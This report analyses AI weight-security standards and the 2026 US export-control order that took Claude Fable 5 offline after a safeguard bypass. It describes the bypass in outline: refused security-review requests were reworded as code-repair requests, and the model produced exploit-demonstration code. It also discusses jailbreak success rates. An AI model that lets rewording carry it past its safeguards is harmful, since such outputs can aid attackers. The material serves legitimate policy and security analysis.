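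In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for the top level. The non-profit task force they drafted it for wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, among others, but neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

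The draft puts the weights on a network with no outside connection and physically limits how fast data can leave the area that holds them. This limit is one of the few protections whose effect is easy to calculate. If the weights take up *W* gigabytes and the hardware lets out at most *r* gigabytes a day, copying them through that exit takes at least *W*/*r* days. With illustrative figures of one terabyte for the model and one gigabyte a day for the limit, copying would take at least 1,000 days, giving defenders a long time to notice. An inspector could measure the limit directly.

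But the calculation holds only for that one exit. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. One forgotten copy would make the limit irrelevant.

### Certificates, break-in tests and inspections

To issue a certificate, an auditor compares a company's security measures with a written standard. At SL3, for example, RAND calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for organisations that handle sensitive government information. A certificate is good evidence that the required measures existed on the systems the auditor examined, but weaker evidence that those measures would stop a thief. RAND warns that an organisation can follow a flexible framework and still be insecure.

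Even the strictest standard on offer, the SL5 draft, would leave an important part of the checking to the company. It borrows its building rules from the US government's standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

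In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in. A successful break-in proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt doesn't prove there is none, just as failing to draw out an ability in a test doesn't prove the model lacks it. RAND's list of attacks also includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired, which a test team can imitate only in part.

The numbers are not very reassuring either. If ten independent attempts all fail, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate still runs up to 28%. And even a small success rate adds up over repeated attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

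1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, attackers who try 20 times have about a 64% chance of getting in at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and defenders repair the weaknesses they find. RAND also notes that its feasibility ratings describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts.

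An on-site inspection can test claims that a company makes in its documents. Inspectors can look for unauthorised devices, count the copies of the weights on the company's systems, and compare the access logs with the list of people who are supposed to have access. An inspection would be a much better way to answer the senators' question about headcount than asking the company for a number. But inspectors need an invitation or a legal right of entry, and their findings only show conditions in the building on the day of the visit.

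These checks examine current defences, so they cannot prove that nobody has already stolen the weights. RAND does recommend one check for past intrusions, a compromise assessment, in which specialists search for traces of them. Traces would prove that someone had got in, but a search that finds none could mean either that nobody did or that the intruder removed the evidence. The second possibility is one reason RAND wants hardware protection for the logs at SL4.

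The absence of known model thefts by states is weak evidence that there have been none. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked, and cites news stories about models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks became known because the models appeared online, but a spy agency would keep its copy secret.

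### What Anthropic's policy claims

Anthropic's safety policy illustrates how much a security claim depends on which attackers it covers. In the 2025 version, Anthropic undertakes to judge whether a model meets its ASL-3 security standard by evaluating whether the model is "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal the weights. This standard is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. A company could fully meet it and still have to answer "no" when two senators ask whether its weights are safe from the Chinese government.

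Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. It also cited RAND's conclusion that security against the most capable states was not yet possible. This argument has some merit, since a promise that no company can keep protects nobody. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its models become worth stealing faster than it can protect them.

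Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external reviewers, and sets rules on what the company may redact before publication. The redacted passages are likely to be the important ones for the security of model weights, so the value of the review will depend on whether the reviewers see the full evidence and test any of it themselves.

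## How a US order took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after release

Officials were still unhappy about Anthropic's list of Mythos users when the company released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking skills that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

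Anthropic said it had made those safeguards stricter than it would have liked. They interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and never claimed that the safeguards were unbreakable. It kept customers' data for 30 days to study and stop such jailbreaks. The later dispute was over how much a narrow jailbreak matters in a model this capable.

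### Amazon's warning

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get information from Fable 5 that they thought an attacker could use. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the finding during a call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted hacking posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day.

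Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, give a different origin for the warning. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were already looking for weaknesses in Fable 5, and the warning was less accidental than the first version suggests.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it stood to lose from any damage to the company. Jassy is therefore unlikely to have exaggerated the problem to hurt a rival, though he could have misjudged it. He also reportedly told Bessent that the hacking skills of every frontier model worried him, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's models.

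### The calls and the letter

By Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials were discussing what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two of them said he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that Anthropic offered them other senior leaders in the meantime, and that he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes.

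In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but did not say what the threat was. Officials say they gave Anthropic a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model. The two accounts may differ little in practice, because Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard by 2:30 pm.

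Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of Cai and Haslett's article, a senior White House official says that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

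Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after the deadline. It barred the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but its other models stayed online.

### Two accounts of the same afternoon

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's "AI czar", gave the government's account in a post on X on Saturday. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to New Kerala (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks said the government had issued the order reluctantly and that he wanted it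 lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an unnamed official said Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork."

| Point in dispute | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
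| Evidence | Amazon's findings, which officials had run past the NSA | The government offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |
| The demand | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
| Anthropic's response | It refused to act and said there was no real issue | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Seriousness of the flaw | The jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" usable | It found minor, known flaws that other public models can also find |

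Sources on Anthropic's side describe the government's approval differently. One told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". Another told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and then approved its release. CEPA, a policy institute, says that both the United States and Britain reviewed the model before launch. A review without objections is weaker than explicit approval, and no law required Anthropic to obtain either. Even explicit approval would not have stopped officials from changing their minds when they saw new evidence, though they would find it harder to argue that the release was reckless.

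Despite its complaint about verbal evidence, Anthropic had a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and had tested whether other models could do the same things. It could therefore judge Amazon's finding, but it couldn't know whether officials had any other reason for concern. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) relays a claim from the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

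Whether Amodei "refused" depends largely on what officials had asked for. He did not agree to withdraw the model that afternoon, and nobody on Anthropic's side claims that he did. But asking for time and information is different from declining to fix a flaw. The senior White House official also said that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". By the company's own timeline, about four hours passed between Amodei's first call and the letter, so "hours" is fair, but that was very little time to assess a technical report and decide whether to recall a product used around the world.

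A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about security and would have avoided the order if it had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The same source called the company "overly confident", which fits the evidence better. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch, but it did not pause access based on someone else's judgement when its own experts disagreed.

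Sacks questioned how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could say that a jailbreak of it was not serious. But under the grading scheme Anthropic later proposed, a jailbreak can be trivial even when the model is very dangerous. Sacks is still right that the stakes are higher for a model like this one, because a bypass that looks minor at first may turn out within days to unlock more.

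### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration had been in dispute since the winter. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic sued and, according to Gold in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, had won at least one early round in court by June.

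A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated" to the June order, and Sacks also denied a link. Some evidence supports this. Bessent and Wiles had met Amodei in April, and Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes the meeting as an effort to keep the Pentagon dispute apart from the company's other dealings with the government. Both officials were central to the June decision, so it did not come only from people who had always opposed Anthropic.

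*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The administration also had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. An official said this was because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. None of this proves that officials acted out of revenge. The quarrel may simply have left both sides less willing to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

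### How a nationality rule became a shutdown

The order relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to control what Americans may send abroad. BIS normally publishes a list of goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

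Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Lutnick named the general risk but, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

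Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents, but it applies to someone like an Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary work visa. The order therefore covered many of Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein points out that these may have included some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

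The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Business customers were even harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many companies build a model into their own software, where foreign employees or automated tools can reach it without logging in to Anthropic. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, and Anthropic had no time to sort its users, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone.

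The order therefore had the effect officials had asked for by telephone, though its text did not require this. It was also poorly suited to the danger, because if Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one, and the order as written did not restrict Americans' access.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lawyers' main objection was that Anthropic had not exported anything. Fable 5 users send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but the weights stay where they are. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security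 Act to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The deemed-export rule doesn't obviously solve the problem, because it requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. According to the Harvard essay, the government will probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rule also exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't count as a release, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should.

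Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Anthropic does release its models' answers to users. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not say which answers or controlled items he meant. Rozenshtein says that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

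The order was also broader than the reason for it. The military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied worldwide, covering Canadian lawyers as well as Chinese intelligence officers. Mayer Brown calls this reach unprecedented.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The First Amendment argument looks weaker than the one about exports because Fable 5's users never see its code, so the government could argue there was no published code to protect. A court might still have treated the model's answers as speech or as information people have a right to receive.

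### The case for acting first

The best argument for the order is that waiting could have been worse. Officials had a report from a credible company that people could get past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skills. They couldn't know by Friday evening whether the bypass would stay narrow. Anthropic could restore access within hours if the alarm proved false, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or hospital. Congress had given the government no power designed for recalling a model, and President Trump's 2 June executive order created only a voluntary review. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that public reports of the models' offensive skills gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

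Amodei had also asked for something like this power. In an essay published two days before the order, he called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. The government would be able to block a model if the tests showed it was unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The order blocked a model without a published test or those protections. Urgency can justify a precautionary pause of a few days, but it is a much less persuasive defence of controls that were still in force two weeks later, when officials had had time to test the bypass properly.

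The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. The government could have assessed the model's general hacking skills before launch, but it would have had only about a day to assess Amazon's jailbreak. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order because the rules did not require it. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

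### Security experts and allies object

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. The letter had over 40 signatures that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief officer for responsible AI.

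The letter's signatories argued that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to review code for flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 had similar abilities. They argued that removing Fable 5 would therefore deprive defenders of a useful tool while leaving attackers with plenty of alternatives. They asked for regulation with a scientific basis, a democratic process and fair enforcement.

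Some critics who also disliked the order were unimpressed by the letter. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer accused some signatories of playing down the same hacking skills they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, called the letter contradictory. Losing a Mythos-class model for a few weeks can do defenders much harm only if such models are better than the alternatives, but the better they are, the more worrying a jailbreak is.

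Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and also signed the letter, had read Amazon's report, so her judgement counts for more than the number of signatures. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report" and that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not an entirely neutral reviewer. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for independent testing instead of reliance on companies' blog posts.

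Abroad, the order looked like proof that the US government could switch off a technology other countries had come to rely on. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Most of the stronger reactions that Nolan collected came from individual politicians. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the order also cut off UK AISI, one of the few bodies with experience of attacking the model's safeguards.

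Christakis (2026) argued in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans were misreading the order. He said it might have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He seems right about the motive, since the order affected American users just as much. But that would not reassure a hospital in Leeds, which lost the model regardless of what Lutnick intended.

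Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order. Its main claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day, so some accounts count 19 days and others "roughly 2.5 weeks". Legion then dropped its case before any court had decided whether letting a foreigner use an AI model is an export (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

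## Whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed, and what restored access

No court examined the technical question behind the order either, which was whether Amazon's researchers had defeated Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the government worked on it privately for two weeks while security experts argued about it in public. The question was hard to settle partly because Anthropic had set the safeguards to block many requests it considered harmless, so someone could get past them without getting anything dangerous.

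### What the safeguards should stop

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers in case the training failed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Anthropic's system card (2026) also lists the development of frontier AI models. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the app automatically switches to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have asked for an automatic switch. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a switch.

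Cybersecurity is hard to police because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. Someone hired to test a company's network tries to break in, just as a criminal would. In July, after the controls had ended, Anthropic published the four categories of request it wants its classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
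| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

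A classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss some dangerous ones that looked innocent. Anthropic therefore made its classifiers more sensitive and accepted that they would block some legitimate work. It calls the probably harmless requests it blocks a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that the conversation switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was asked about recent literature on jailbreaks as research for the article.

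The boundary between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws is especially hard to draw because it depends on what other models can do, so it moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. A classifier also has to predict from a request and some code how hard the flaws will be to find, before anyone knows what flaws the code contains.

The data Anthropic keeps for 30 days includes traffic from business customers and through other companies' cloud services, and helps it spot attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic says it does not train new models on this data and that it logs each time a person views it. In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company introduced new safeguards for businesses alongside Fable 5.1. It said these could protect customers just as well as keeping no data would, while still letting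 it police malicious use.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic ranks minor jailbreaks below narrow harmful and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets past the safeguards only for requests in the safety margin, or sometimes for ambiguous requests. On 30 June, the company said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

Anthropic claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though at launch it disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one during a brief period of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as saying that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

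Whether this counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. At launch, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. CNAS uses the term for any added text that gets forbidden answers to many different requests. A jailbreak could easily meet CNAS's definition without meeting Anthropic's.

Fable 5's safeguards were not unusually weak. CNAS reports that in April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours. The balance between attack and defence also shifts quickly. In January, Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts on its defences over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger attack method that made jailbreaks easier to find again.

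Anthropic's other launch evidence mostly covered known methods. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests that each sought a single answer, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This was a good result, but the technique that caused the trouble in June barely resembled a jailbreak.

### What Amazon's researchers got

Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, described the finding in a blog post. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris called this process "multistep and manual" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and said the researchers had planted some of the flaws.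 According to Anthropic, the model in one case wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris considered all this routine defensive work. Willison quotes an Atlantic article in which she called it "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic was not paying her. But Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses.

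An unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed the reviewer as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. A critic of the order, thezvi, had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken about the report's contents.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It says that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It names eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller ones.

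### A bypass, but how dangerous?

Anthropic and the officials were largely answering different questions. The officials asked whether someone had bypassed a safeguard, and after consulting the NSA they were sure someone had. Anthropic's question was whether doing so gave an attacker anything new.

Officials were right that there had been a bypass. Fable 5 refused the researchers' request, then did much of the same work when they reworded it. Anthropic calls this a bypass and trained a new classifier to stop it, though Moussouris denied that it was a "guardrail bypass" and thezvi wrote that there had been no jailbreak.

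The categories that Anthropic published in July also don't fit well with its description of the finding as minor. Anthropic lists repairing known flaws as benign but developing exploits as high-risk, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw. The code was a short demonstration, far less than a finished cyberweapon, but by these categories the classifiers should probably have caught it.

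The published evidence favours Anthropic's view of the danger. An attacker gains very little by coaxing Fable 5 into work that a smaller model can do just as well. Anthropic made this comparison itself, but it has some outside support. According to TechSpot, Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the order, said he had reviewed the underlying research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

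The comparison can't show whether the same technique would make Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which is what officials had most reason to fear. Amazon's researchers used flaws they already knew about, which turned out to be easy, and a test that every model passes can't show which model is best.

thezvi puts the government's best argument as a story about a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers. The flowers are no great loss, but the bear is out. He didn't think the argument applied here, and he proposed an experiment to test it. Take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Let someone who doesn't know where the flaw is attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and let others try with the weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 does no better, the bypass added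 no danger. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level skills, and a result like this would support that claim much better than its comparison on easy flaws.

The system card describes the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, which is ambiguous in the same way. Amazon's finding doesn't refute this claim if breaking the safeguards means getting advanced hacking help, but if it means getting any answer Anthropic meant to block, a reworded request was enough to break them.

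### Guardrails that nobody can get past

A patch for one technique might not have satisfied the government. The Decoder suggested that the government could be demanding "unhackable" models, and warned that talks would be tough if it insisted on this before allowing them abroad. Anthropic had itself added to concern about jailbreaks. Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it unlocked dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology.

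Experts thought the demand was impossible to meet. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples make it more accurate, but it will always receive requests unlike any it has seen, and it will misjudge some of them.

Resilient Cyber cites a more formal argument by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the same Commerce Department that issued the order. In a proof published in June, Vassilev extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics, to AI guardrails. He concluded that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible attack, roughly because people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways.

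Safeguards can still be useful. The proof implies that some way past them always exists, but not that anyone will find it quickly or get anything dangerous by using it. Anthropic said at launch that it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. A government can reasonably ask for evidence that Anthropic has achieved this. But if it asks for a model that nobody can ever jailbreak, the only sure way to comply is to keep the model offline.

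Moussouris objected more specifically that any fix for Amazon's technique would make the model less useful to defenders, because programmers routinely ask for repairs. She was right that a fix would have a drawback, since Anthropic admits that the classifier it built in response flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Two weeks of tests in Washington

After the order, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, a US official says that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. According to the official, CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes weren't good enough, and it had to make more. The official says that the heads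 of the various agencies then gradually approved the changes, and that the government had run its own tests.

Anthropic gave a much more flattering account of the testing on 30 June, writing that CAISI researchers had tested its earlier and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fail to stop the one technique that officials cared about. CAISI may also have become more positive after the later fixes, though this wouldn't explain its praise for the original safeguards.

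Neither account comes directly from the testers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in passing on praise, and the official in showing that the order had forced real improvements. The statement that CAISI and the NSA rejected a first set of changes is at least specific, but readers can't learn from "extraordinarily strong" which attacks CAISI tried or how many worked.

The most precise public claim is Anthropic's statement that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified this, but Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement that CAISI verified the figure. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on, either. With no failures in *n* attempts, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + *z*²), so a tester would need 381 straight blocks for the lower end to reach 99%.

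A rate of 99% also sounds safer than it may be. If each attempt independently had a 99% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

At a block rate of 99%, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after 69 attempts. At 99.9%, the chance of a success in 100 attempts would be about 10%, so the exact figure behind "over 99%" matters a lot.

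As with break-ins, real attempts are not independent. If a classifier blocks a prompt once, it will probably block the same prompt again, so repeating it 100 times may work little better than trying it once. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each failure could have a better than 63% chance of success. But Anthropic's monitoring should detect 100 blocked requests from one account.

A successful bypass may also be harmless. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If weaker models can find the same flaws, the attacker could have used one of those instead. A 63% chance of one success would be alarming if the technique unlocked advanced hacking, but this technique mostly results in repaired code.

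### What came back, and on what terms

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the less restricted model, for a set of US organisations, making it the first to return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

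This order of return makes sense, because Amazon's technique hardly mattered to users for whom Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards. thezvi gave much the same reason for arguing that officials had no grounds to restrict Mythos 5 at all. The officials' earlier doubts about foreign members of Project Glasswing better explain why the controls covered it. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining members, including those abroad.

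Fable 5 followed with the new classifier. By Anthropic's own figure, some attempts with the known technique could still succeed against the version that officials approved. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, a much vaguer standard than a block rate.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. The company will give officials early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with technical staff available to help. When someone finds a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research. It will also work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry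 standard.

Early access to the safeguards could prevent a repeat of June by letting government testers attack the protected product before its public release. But the company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and officials had reviewed Fable 5 before launch without objecting. Notification would not have made much difference in June either, because Amazon told the White House directly.

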